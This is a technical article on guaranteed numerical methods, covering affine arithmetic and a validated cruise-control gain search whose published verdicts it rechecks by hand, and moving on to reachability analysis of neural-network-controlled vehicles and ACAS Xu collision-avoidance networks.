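The solver avoids this by using affine arithmetic. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The interval [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε. Half of that is 0.25 + 0.25ε, with the same ε, so subtracting it from the original leaves 0.25 + 0.25ε, which is exactly [0, 0.5].

Adding the truncation error gives [−0.094, 0.688], which contains the true range at time 0.5, [0, 0.607]. The error term is necessary because the exact range of Euler's formula leaves out some of the true solutions.

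Affine forms also help with the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45 degrees and the solver encloses it in a new upright square, the sides grow by a factor of √2. Eight such turns return the original square to its starting position, but the enclosure is now sixteen times as wide. An affine form describes a set called a zonotope, which can rotate without this growth. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot simulated an undamped oscillator for 100 seconds, and the boxes did not grow.

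Products are less convenient because multiplying two affine forms produces squares and cross terms of the noise symbols, which the solver replaces with a new, independent symbol. Squaring 0.5 + 0.5ε this way gives [−0.5, 1], whereas plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Each step also adds new symbols, so the solver periodically merges the smallest ones.

One of the 2015 article's test equations illustrates how much overestimation can remain in practice. It describes a nonlinear oscillator driven by a sine wave whose frequency is known only to lie in [2.78, 2.79]. After 196 steps, the largest truncation error is about 0.00000009, yet the computed range for the position at time 10 is −1.63 to 1.69. Without its cubic term, the equation has an exact solution, in which the uncertain frequency spreads the position by only about 0.03. The cubic term may change that figure somewhat,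 but most of the computed width is probably overestimation that better numerical accuracy would hardly reduce.

### The cruise control

The car has mass m and speed v, and friction opposes its motion with a force bv. The controller applies the force Kp·e + Ki·∫e, where e is the target speed minus the actual speed. Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues set b = 50 and let the mass lie anywhere in [990, 1010]. The car starts from rest with a target speed of 10. At time 10, the speed must be within 2 per cent of the target (in [9.8, 10.2]) and its rate of change must be within ±0.2. They search for Kp in [1, 4000] and Ki in [1, 120].

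These numbers closely match a teaching exercise from the 1990s, *Example: Modeling a Cruise Control System*, in which a constant engine force of 500 newtons takes more than 100 seconds to bring a 1,000-kilogram car to 10 metres per second. The 2015 article gives the target as 10 kilometres per hour at one point, but the unit does not affect the percentage error for the linear model.

A second model adds air drag of 0.4v², which makes the plant nonlinear. The nonlinearity is mild, since the drag at the target speed is 40, compared with 500 for the linear friction. It still rules out using the characteristic polynomial, but the validated simulation needs no change other than the added drag term.

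For each box of gains, the algorithm simulates the car over the whole box and the whole range of masses, and then applies these rules in order:

1. If the computed speed lies entirely within [9.8, 10.2] and the computed rate of change entirely within [−0.2, 0.2], accept the box.
2. Otherwise, if the box is wider than 1 and the computed speed range contains the target, 10, cut the box in half and test both halves.
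3. Otherwise, if the box is wider than 1, reject it.
4. Otherwise, drop the box without a conclusion.

A box therefore ends up accepted, rejected or dropped. Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues show the paving for each of the two models as a picture, with accepted boxes in blue and rejected ones in red. They give no areas, box counts or running times.

For the linear model, the exact solution shows which gains should meet the requirement. At a mass of 1,000 and Kp = 900, the requirement holds for Ki from about 25 to 75. At Kp = 1,400, it holds from about 24 up to the search limit of 120. Above Kp = 2,450, every Ki in the search range works, because the proportional term alone brings the speed to within 2 per cent. Air drag raises this Kp threshold to about 2,640.

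### Rejected gains that meet the requirement

An accepted box is valid, because the computed set contains the true outcome for every pair of gains in the box and every mass.

Rejection proves much less, because a rejected box can still contain good gains. Suppose Kp is fixed at 1,400 and the mass at 1,000, while Ki ranges from 1 to 60. The exact speeds at time 10 then run from 9.66 to 9.97. This range is not inside [9.8, 10.2], so the first rule does not apply. It does not contain 10 either, so the third rule rejects the whole box. Yet every Ki above about 24 meets the requirement. These values make up about three fifths of the box and include Ki = 35, which the article presents as validated. Looser bounds would have helped here, because if overestimation had stretched the computed range as far as 10, the algorithm would have cut the box and could have found the good gains.

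The article's prose describes a different rule, in which the algorithm splits every wide box that fails the first test and rejects a box once it is too narrow to split. This fixes the example above but calls boxes "rejected" when they are only undetermined. The article's definition of a paving has the same problem. It calls a box "outer" if the box is not contained in the solution set, but an outer box should have no point in common with the set.

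A sound test for invalidity has to compare whole ranges. A box is invalid if the computed speed range does not overlap [9.8, 10.2], or if the computed range for the rate of change does not overlap [−0.2, 0.2]. With Kp = 1,400, Ki from 1 to 20 gives speeds from 9.66 to 9.78, so that box is provably invalid. If a box passes neither this test nor the one for acceptance, the algorithm should treat it as undetermined, as SIVIA does. The course slides *Validated simulation of ODEs* (Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2020) give both kinds of test: a solution finishes in a region if the computed set lies inside it, and is outside the region at some time if the computed set does not overlap it.

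Some gains near the boundary work for a car of 1,010 kilograms but fail for one of 990 kilograms. A simulation with the mass fixed at 990 kilograms can prove these gains invalid, which a simulation over the whole mass range can't do.

Rauh and colleagues exclude a candidate controller from their search only after proving that it violates a constraint or does worse on the optimization objective than another candidate. They keep splitting the remaining candidates.

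### Checking the verdicts by hand

The gap between "rejected" and "invalid" seems to have affected the published results. Differentiating the linear model once gives an equation for the speed error:

m·e″ + (Kp + b)·e′ + Ki·e = 0, with e(0) = 10 and e′(0) = −10·Kp/m.

Its solution is a sum of two exponentials. For m = 1,000, Kp = 1,400 and Ki = 35, the characteristic roots are −0.0246 and −1.4254. The starting values give the slow exponential a coefficient of 0.182, and by time 10 the fast one has died out. The remaining error is 0.182 × e^(−0.246) = 0.142, or 1.4 per cent of the target speed. The same calculation covers all three pairs of gains whose responses the article plots for the linear model:

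| Kp | Ki | Error at time 10 | Meets the requirement | Article's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 35 | 1.4% | yes | validated |
| 900 | 40 | 0.45% | yes | rejected |
| 600 | 1 | 7.5% | no | too slow |

The rate of change is about 0.01 or less in all three cases, far below the limit of 0.2. The calculation agrees with the article on the first and third pairs but not on the second. The uncertain mass does not explain the disagreement, because the error stays between 0.41 and 0.48 per cent for masses from 990 to 1,010 kilograms. A stricter tolerance would not explain it either, since the rejected pair has both a smaller error and a smaller rate of change than the validated one. The article also describes (900, 40) as rejected for the model with air drag, where the errors are roughly 1.6 per cent for the first pair and 0.8 per cent for the second.

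The weaker proportional gain ends up closer to the target because it lets more error accumulate during the approach. Holding a speed of 10 against friction takes a force of 500. At the target the error is zero, so the proportional term contributes nothing and the accumulated error has to supply the whole force. With Kp = 1,400, the car gets near the target before much error has accumulated, and the last 1 or 2 per cent then decays with a time constant of about 40 seconds. With Kp = 900, the car approaches more slowly and accumulates more error, so it has less left to correct.

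Before computing the pavings, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues simulate the linear model with Kp in [900, 950] and Ki in [35, 45]. Because some of the computed boxes cross the limit at time 10, they conclude that some of these gains are unsatisfactory. The exact solution, however, gives an error of at most about 1.1 per cent for all of these gains and any mass in the range. If the simulation used the stated settings, overestimation caused the crossing.

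The settings might also have differed from those reported. A deadline of 4.5 seconds would give errors of 1.8 and 2.2 per cent for the first two pairs, which would fit the published labels, but the article gives the deadline as 10 seconds. Whatever the cause, the mistake is on the safe side, because it discards a good controller rather than certifying a bad one.

For the model with drag, the article also compares its gains with a pair from the literature, Kp = 232.58 and Ki = 1,000, and reports a large overshoot and "strong instability". The loop oscillates, with swings of nearly a quarter of the target speed at time 10, but the oscillation dies away, so the loop is technically stable. The comparison is also unfair because the gains come from LibreTexts' *Modeling and PID Controller Example*, which tuned them for a 1,400-kilogram electric car on a hilly road, with a controller that sets the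 motor current and adds a constant offset.

### Certifying a finished controller

The cruise-control search splits the ranges of the controller gains and keeps the plant's uncertainty fixed. To certify an existing controller, the algorithm fixes the gains and splits a box of plant parameters instead. The simulation and the tests stay the same. DynIBEX, the solver that grew out of this work, accepts uncertain parameters without treating them as extra state variables, so it works for both tasks.

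Take the gains (1400, 35), keep the mass in [990, 1010], and let the friction coefficient b vary around its nominal value of 50. If the bounds were exact, the search would start like this:

| Friction b | Speed at time 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| [30, 70] | partly below 9.8 | undetermined |
| [30, 50] | within [9.8, 10.2] | valid |
| [50, 70] | partly below 9.8 | undetermined |
| [50, 60] | within [9.8, 10.2] | valid |
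| [60, 70] | partly below 9.8 | undetermined |
| [65, 70] | entirely below 9.8 | invalid |

Further cuts would converge on an upper limit just above 60. Friction can fall to zero, so the upper limit sets the margin, which is about 10, or 20 per cent of the nominal friction.

For the gains (900, 40), friction can lie anywhere between 20 and almost 70 without causing a failure. The nearest failure is nearly 20 from the nominal value, so the controller the article rejected has about twice the friction margin of the one it validated. These figures come from the exact linear solution. A validated simulation would certify slightly smaller margins, depending on its overestimation, and would be the natural way to get any guaranteed figure for the model with air drag.

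This certificate is narrower than the Routh test's because it covers only one manoeuvre, from rest to a speed of 10, and applies only at time 10. A car at 10.2 that is still gaining 0.2 per second at that time meets the requirement but leaves the permitted band immediately afterwards. The certificate also doesn't limit overshoot before time 10, and Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues suggest adding such a limit.

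Rauh and colleagues describe how to use a finite simulation to draw a conclusion about all later times. They simulate a whole box of states around the equilibrium. If all the solutions lie strictly inside the original box at some later time, and the model doesn't depend explicitly on time, the same argument applies again from there. They take this as a proof of stability, and add that the starting box usually has to be split for the proof to succeed.

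Splitting states as well as parameters soon requires a lot of computation. *Control of nonlinear switched systems based on validated simulation* (2016) applies bisection and validated simulation to plants whose controller switches between a few fixed modes, and divides the state space instead of the gains. Its conclusion describes exponential growth in computation as inherent in guaranteed methods but "not prohibitive", and suggests breaking large systems into smaller ones or replacing them with simpler models whose error can be bounded.

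The simulation also gets slower as the number of states n grows. Directly computing the truncation error of a fourth-order method takes a number of operations proportional to n⁵, so doubling the states multiplies the work by 32. The 2020 course slides give a rearranged calculation in which the number of operations is proportional only to n. This makes each simulation faster but does not reduce the number of boxes.

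Finding one good setting doesn't require paving the parameter space. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses gradients to search for parameters that meet requirements written in a formal language for behaviour over time. It computes guaranteed reachable sets only for the parameters it finds. In one test on a biochemical model, it adjusted the parameters until it could verify a limit that the original model had violated.

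## Reachable sets of a vehicle steered by a neural network

The cruise control computed its command from two gains. The vehicle that Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, analyse gets its commands from a network with 10,802 weights and biases. It drives towards the origin of a plane and has to go around a circular obstacle. Its state consists of two position coordinates, a heading φ and a speed v. The network sets the acceleration u₁ and the front-wheel angle u₂, and the vehicle then moves according to

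- pₓ′ = v cos(φ + β) and p_y′ = v sin(φ + β)
- φ′ = (v/ℓ) sin β and v′ = u₁ + w,

where β is a slip angle that depends on u₂, ℓ is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of mass, and w is a disturbance.

The network learned to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans 20 steps ahead to compute each command. Jafarpour and colleagues simulated 65,000 drives with that controller and trained the network on the resulting 1.3 million pairs of state and command. The network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and every neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

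The vehicle starts with both coordinates in [7.9, 8.1], a heading within 0.01 radians of −120 degrees, and a speed between 1.99 and 2.01. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the vehicle can reach from this box. Computing that set exactly is intractable, so the method encloses it in a box at each moment. The controller is safe from every starting state if none of these boxes touches the obstacle, but the result is undetermined if one does. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) therefore describe such guarantees as one-sided in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*.

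### Bounds on a network's output

Interval bound propagation applies interval arithmetic to a network one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2], and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is u = h₁ − h₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 5], and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3], which ReLU turns into [0, 3]. The output bounds are therefore [1, 5] − [0, 3] = [−2, 5], while the true range is [0, 4]. The extra width comes from the dependency problem, since the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂ require different inputs.

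Linear bound propagation avoids much of this excess by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. The version that Jafarpour and colleagues use is CROWN, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2018. In the example, the first neuron never receives a negative input, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron's input z = x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. On [−1, 3], ReLU(z) lies above the line z and below the line 0.75(z + 1), which joins the two ends of its graph. Substituting these lines into u = h₁ − h₂ gives

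0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75 ≤ u ≤ 2x₂.

Over the input box, these bounds give [−0.5, 4]. The upper end is exact and the lower end is off by 0.5. The two linear functions are also useful because they describe how the output varies with the inputs. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes linear bounds like these backwards from the output, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the inputs. For k layers of M neurons each, the computation grows as k²M³.

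Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, a comparison of verification tools, that neural network verification is NP-complete. Plain interval propagation also has a limit that training cannot remove. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also proved that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that interval analysis proves robust to that radius.

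These theorems concern classifiers and a single interval evaluation of each region. An analyst who certifies a controller can still tighten the bounds by splitting the region, though the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Losing the link between state and command

The closed loop depends on how the command responds to the state, so tight bounds on the network's output are not enough. For example, the plant x′ = x + u is unstable on its own, but the controller u = −2x turns it into x′ = −x, and every trajectory decays to zero. States that start in [−1, 1] lie within ±0.37 after one second.

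If we now bound the controller and the plant separately, the command lies in [−2r, 2r] for x in [−r, r]. The plant calculation then has to allow for every command in that range at every state. At x = r this includes u = 2r, which would push the state outwards at a rate of 3r, although the real controller gives −2r there. The computed half-width therefore obeys r′ = 3r and grows to about 20 after one second, 55 times the true value. Better bounds on the command can't reduce this error, because they are already exact.

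Trapiello and colleagues describe the same failure in verification tools that chain a plant analyser to a network analyser. Each analyser may be accurate alone, but the dependence between state and command is lost whenever one passes a set to the other. They extend the affine arithmetic of the cruise-control solver by passing the noise symbols that describe the state through the network as well, so terms in the command can still cancel terms in the plant.

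### One trajectory that bounds all the others

Jafarpour and colleagues keep plain boxes but are careful about where they evaluate the controller. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. To move the upper bound on a coordinate, it is enough to know how fast trajectories can move outwards on the face where that coordinate equals its upper bound. For a plant with n states, this gives 2n differential equations:

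- The lower bound on xᵢ changes at the smallest value of xᵢ′ on the face where xᵢ is at its lower bound.
- The upper bound on xᵢ changes at the largest value of xᵢ′ on the face where xᵢ is at its upper bound.

These equations form the embedding system. A single trajectory of this system, started from the corners of the initial box, bounds every trajectory of the original system. The vehicle has four states, so its embedding system has eight.

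In the one-dimensional example, the upper face is the single point x = r, where the command is −2r. The upper bound then changes at r − 2r = −r, which is exact. For a network, the minimum and maximum over a face are too hard to compute, so Jafarpour and colleagues replace them with an inclusion function for the plant and CROWN's bounds for the network. They compare three ways to do this:

- The "global" version uses one range of commands for the whole box, and so loses the link.
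- The "hybrid" version runs CROWN once on the whole box and evaluates the resulting linear functions on each face.
- The "local" version runs CROWN again on every face, eight times per step for the vehicle.

For ReLU networks, the local boxes provably lie inside the hybrid ones, which lie inside the global ones. On the vehicle, the hybrid and local boxes are close in size and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid version is the best choice because it takes about as long as the global one, while the local version is much slower.

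With two or more states, evaluating the controller on faces no longer recovers the whole link. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show this on the plant x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u with the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. They look for boxes with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂ that no trajectory leaves:

| Method | How fast x₂ can grow when x₂ = ξ₂ | Boxes certified |
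|---|---|---|
| Plant and controller separate | 3ξ₁ + 3ξ₂ from the controller, ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ from the plant | none |
| Interconnection-based | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | ξ₁/ξ₂ from 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Interaction-based | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | ξ₁/ξ₂ from 0.5 to 2.5 |

The interconnection-based approach uses the hybrid idea of fixing x₂ at the face in both the plant and the controller. But x₁ still varies along that face, and it affects x₂′ directly with coefficient 1 and through the controller with coefficient −3. The method adds the worst cases of these two effects as if they could occur together. The interaction-based approach adds the coefficients to get −2 before taking bounds, which gives an exact result for this linear loop.

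For a nonlinear plant controlled by a neural network, the interaction-based approach bounds the plant's slopes with respect to state and command, multiplies the command slopes by CROWN's linear coefficients, and adds the results to the state slopes. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the interaction-based bounds are at least as tight as the interconnection-based ones when the plant is linear. On the nonlinear vehicle, the interaction-based boxes are tighter at first but looser over longer horizons, because the slope bounds loosen as the boxes grow. Intersecting the two bounds at every step is tighter than using either alone, and bounding the slopes by varying the variables one at a time also helps considerably.

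The theorem about the embedding system assumes its exact solution. The experiments use ordinary numerical methods, mostly Euler's, with no reported bound on the truncation error, so the computed boxes are not quite proven to contain every reachable state. A validated solver would supply that bound but require more computation.

### The wrapping effect

Even perfect bounds on the faces can produce boxes that are far too wide. Under x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, points circle the origin, so a square of starting points rotates without changing size and returns to its original position after 2π seconds. In the embedding system, the half-width of each side grows at a rate equal to the half-width of the other, so both grow like eᵗ. After one turn, the box is too wide by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. The eight 45-degree rotations in the previous section widened the box only 16-fold because they re-boxed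 the set eight times rather than continuously.

Splitting the square reduces the excess width slowly. If we cut it into 100 smaller squares and follow each one separately, the union of the resulting sets is still about 54 times too wide. Halving the size of the pieces roughly halves the excess. Jafarpour and colleagues note in their second article that with any embedding system, even the one with the tightest possible inclusion function, the excess may shrink only in proportion to the size of the starting set.

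Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, try to spend the splits where they matter. They bound the distance between a true trajectory and the computed box at time t by

e^(ct) × (initial error) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c) × (a × network error + b × disturbance width).

The constants a and b measure how strongly commands and disturbances act on the plant, and c is the rate at which boxes expand. If c is negative, the loop contracts and the effect of the initial box decays, but if c is positive, every contribution to the box's size grows exponentially. Smaller boxes reduce the initial error, and recomputing the CROWN bounds on them reduces the network error. Computing these bounds takes most of the running time, so the algorithm lets the user split boxes without recomputing them.

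The vehicle's network updates its commands every 0.25 seconds. For each such interval, the algorithm does the following:

1. It follows a box through the first tenth of the interval and measures how fast it widens.
2. It extrapolates to the end of the interval.
3. If the predicted width exceeds a threshold, it goes back to the start of the interval and halves the box along all four axes, which gives 16 pieces. Otherwise it follows the box to the end.

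The table gives the results after 1.25 seconds, with at most two rounds of splitting. The volume is measured for the single box that encloses all the pieces, and the thresholds apply to the two position coordinates.

| CROWN recomputed on | Splitting rule | Run time (s) | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| first round of pieces | all at the start | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| first round of pieces | threshold 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
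| first round of pieces | threshold 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| both rounds | all at the start | 4.27 | 0.80 |
| both rounds | threshold 0.2 | 3.33 | 0.79 |
| both rounds | threshold 0.25 | 2.64 | 0.99 |

Guided splitting reduces the run time by between 14 and 38 per cent, but in one of the four cases it produces a larger box. Recomputing CROWN on the smaller pieces matters more, since it roughly halves the volume. All of these boxes are large compared with the starting one, whose volume in all four states is 0.000016. If the final volumes also count all four states, each side has grown fifteen- to nineteenfold on average in little more than a second. Some of that growth may be real, because nearby starting states can lead to different commands, but the volumes alone don't separate real growth from overestimation.

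On a standard linear test problem with two states, guided splitting gave a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds. The best splitting method from outside the group, ReachLP with 16 uniform pieces, gave 0.010 in 3.15 seconds. The group's second article reports 0.0099 in 1.76 seconds for guided splitting under what appear to be the same settings, so its advantage in area is less certain than its advantage in speed.

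Another remedy is to change the shape of the enclosure. In *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) add auxiliary variables such as y = x₁ + x₂ to the system and bound these as well. A bound on x₁ + x₂ cuts off a corner of the box. It also tightens the bounds on x₁ and x₂, as the contractor for z = x + y did in the first section. The program applies this tightening at every moment of the simulation.

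In the rotation example, also bounding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ turns the square enclosure into an octagon. After one turn, the octagon is about 16 times too wide, compared with 535 times for the square. Bounding more directions reduces the factor further.

With many auxiliary variables, the question is which relations between them to use. Each new variable contributes one relation, and any weighted sum of relations is another one that may give tighter bounds. Finding the tightest bounds takes two linear programs per variable at every evaluation. Gould and colleagues instead try each relation alone and then a fixed number of weighted sums of each pair. They call this subspace sampling, and they prove that adding a variable never loosens the refined bounds. On a nonlinear oscillator with two states, they compare it with the linear programs:

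| Auxiliary variables | Final size, sampling | Time (s) | Final size, linear programs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.4 | 0.026 | 29.4 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.021 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.027 | 1.3 | 23.6 |

They also verify that a platoon of six vehicles, with 24 states and 12 auxiliary variables, avoids an obstacle, although the unrefined boxes overlap it. The refinement took 2 seconds for six vehicles but 35 seconds for twelve, where CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes, was faster at 13 seconds. The platoon's leader follows commands computed in advance, so the example doesn't test the method on a neural network. In their second article, Jafarpour and colleagues did use two such auxiliary variables with a neural controller, for a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, and proved that the cart reaches its target region.

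### Adding an uncertain parameter

The vehicle studies vary the starting state but fix the plant's parameters, so they do not certify a safety margin for any parameter. To include an uncertain parameter, such as an unknown gain g that multiplies the steering command, an analyst can add g as a fifth state with the equation g′ = 0 or treat it as a disturbance that lies in a given interval.

An uncertain gain can be modeled as a disturbance or as a state with zero derivative, which keeps its initial value. Jafarpour and colleagues define a disturbance as any piecewise continuous signal that stays within its bounds, so a gain modeled this way can vary over time. This definition includes constant signals, so a safety proof for the disturbance model also covers a constant gain. A proof for constant gains does not cover varying ones, because a varying gain can take the system to states that no constant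 gain can.

The reachable set can be much larger when an uncertain parameter may vary over time than when it is constant. Let x′ = p cos t, with x starting at 0 and p in [−1, 1]. If p is constant, x equals p sin t and returns to 0 at t = π. If p may vary, it can switch from 1 to −1 when the cosine changes sign, and x reaches 2 at t = π.

Declaring p a state does not by itself capture this benefit in a box method. The box for (x, p) doesn't record which x belongs to which p, so the embedding system still uses p = 1 at one moment and p = −1 at another, and gives the same bounds of ±2. Splitting the range of p into ten pieces of width 0.2 restores the distinction, and each run then gives ±0.2 at t = π, as does their union. The split works with either formulation, as long as the real parameter is constant and therefore stays in its piece. It is not valid for a disturbance that varies over time,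 because the signal could move from one piece to another.

If the algorithm halves every axis, adding the parameter as a state also increases the computation per split, because the vehicle's set is divided into 32 pieces instead of 16. Keeping the parameter separate lets the analyst split it alone, so certifying a safety margin takes less computation.

Gould and colleagues include one example with very uncertain parameters, an enzyme reaction with six reaction rates each known only to within a factor of ten. The starting concentrations are exact, and the three auxiliary variables are combinations that the reaction conserves, so the bounds on these variables never widen. The resulting bounds are useful but cover only the first 0.04 time units.

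### Rival tools

The main competitors to box methods enclose the reachable set in more flexible shapes. POLAR and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval error term. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can be curved. These shapes preserve more of the link between state and command but take longer to compute when there are many states. Jafarpour and colleagues measured this in their second article on platoons in which a network steers the leader and classical controllers steer the followers. The table gives run times in seconds:

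| Vehicles | States | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | no result |

The box methods clearly scale better here, even though the models given to POLAR and JuliaReach were simpler and left out the disturbances. The network has four inputs however long the platoon is, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would handle networks that take 200 states as input. The horizon is also short, at 1.5 seconds.

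Jafarpour and colleagues' method is weakest over long horizons. On the shared benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, they verified three problems, with run times ranging from much faster than POLAR's to 40 times slower. They could not verify the others, which they attribute to long horizons and the build-up of overestimation.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the newest edition of the competition, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks according to the proceedings, *ARCH26* (2026). The 2025 edition had five tools, including immrax, the successor to the software used for the vehicle. immrax modeled the network as updating its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command for a fixed interval. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two benchmarks to this assumption. A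 certificate computed for continuous updates may not hold for a controller that updates its command ten times a second.

In 2025, CORA used the more flexible shapes on the 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 separate problems for it. Each problem has a fixed plant and a box of starting states. CORA proved 14 of the problems safe, found violations in seven and left two undetermined. For each violation, it first found a failing run by simulation and then confirmed it with guaranteed bounds. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers a starting box with sides 40 per cent of the specified length, which is less than 3 per cent of the specified volume.

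One undetermined problem is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four state variables. Simulated runs appeared stable, but CORA's reachable set grew very large over the 40-second horizon. Jafarpour and colleagues had verified the same speed limit with plain boxes in a quarter of a second, but their four starting sets may not cover the full box used in 2025. In a robot navigation problem, training made a larger difference than the choice of tool. CORA needed 423 seconds for an ordinary network and 2 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

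## An aircraft collision-avoidance system made of neural networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, picks one of five turn rates every second, whereas the vehicle's network could output any steering angle. Each choice also determines which neural network makes the next one. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues analysed this closed loop in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), using validated simulation and guaranteed bounds on the networks' outputs. They proved that no collision follows from 90.3 per cent of the starting states they considered.

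### The networks and the encounter

The original system looks up its advice in tables of about 2 gigabytes, which are too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate the tables in a few megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs are the distance between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, both relative to the ownship's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

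The five outputs are scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). The controller issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Clavière and colleagues put both aircraft at the same altitude, which sets that time to zero and leaves five networks, one for each previous advisory.

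In the encounter, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies at 600 feet per second without turning. The run starts when the intruder crosses a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship, the assumed sensor range, and ends when it leaves that circle. A distance below 500 feet between the aircraft counts as a collision.

In slides from a November 2020 talk, Clavière and colleagues write the motion as x′ = −v_int sin ψ, y′ = v_int cos ψ − v_own and ψ′ = −u. Here x and y are the intruder's position to the right of and ahead of the ownship, ψ is its relative heading, and u is the turn rate. These equations omit the rotation of the intruder's relative position when the ownship turns, which adds uy to x′ and −ux to y′. At a distance of 8,000 feet and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the missing terms amount to about 420 feet per second. Clavière and colleagues call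 the model simplified, but if the verification also omitted these terms, its proofs apply to a motion that differs from a real turn.

The uncertain quantities are the intruder's starting position on the circle and its heading. Unlike a car's mass, these change during the run, but sorting their starting values into boxes works the same way because the outcome is still a function of those values. The quantity to bound is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run, minus 500 feet. Because the intruder may come from any direction, there is no nominal encounter from which to measure a margin. Clavière and colleagues instead report coverage, the share of the starting set that they proved safe.

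The starting set needs many boxes, because a single box around the circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft collide. Dividing the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the inward headings into 316 slices of 0.01 radians gives 198,764 cells, each enclosed in its own box.

### One control period

The algorithm works with symbolic states. A symbolic state is a box of plant states paired with the one turn command in force. Each cell starts as a single symbolic state with the command "clear of conflict". For every second of flight, the algorithm does the following:

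1. It encloses the motion with DynIBEX, the solver from the cruise-control work, in ten smaller steps with the command held fixed. If any of these enclosures overlaps the collision circle, the proof fails for this cell.
2. It selects the network that belongs to the current command and converts the box at the start of the second into network inputs, using interval arithmetic.
3. It bounds the five scores by abstract interpretation, which means running a calculation on sets instead of single values. The tool, ReluVal, combines intervals with linear expressions in the inputs.
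4. It keeps every advisory that could have the lowest score and pairs each one with the box at the end of the second.
5. It stops following any symbolic state that lies entirely outside the sensor circle.

The controller computes each advisory from the state at the start of one second, and the advisory takes effect at the start of the next. This delay allows for the controller's computing time. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2021) name DeepPoly as an alternative to ReluVal in a French summary, *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones*. DeepPoly bounds each neuron with linear functions, as CROWN does.

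Suppose the bounds are [0.2, 0.5] for clear of conflict, [0.4, 0.7] for weak left, and entirely above 0.6 for the other three. Clear of conflict never scores above 0.5, so those three can't have the lowest score, but weak left can. The algorithm therefore has to follow both possible advisories, pairing the whole box with each. Any one state in the box leads to only one advisory, so some of the state-advisory pairs it follows can't occur. From then on, the algorithm keeps a separate box for each advisory, which is possible only because there are so few.

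### Joining symbolic states

If every box permitted all five advisories, a single cell would produce 5²⁰ symbolic states after 20 seconds, about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues cap the number at five. When there are more, the algorithm finds the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, repeating this until five remain. The cap can't be lower because boxes with different advisories can't be joined. With this cap, the work per cell grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

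The joined box contains both old boxes, so the proof remains sound, but it also contains states that were in neither. For example, if two squares with 100-foot sides have centres 600 feet apart in one direction and 800 feet in the other, the squares together cover 20,000 square feet, while the box around them covers 630,000. If one group of trajectories passes safely to the left of the ownship and another safely to the right, their joined box can cover the collision circle. The cell then stays undetermined even though both groups were safe.

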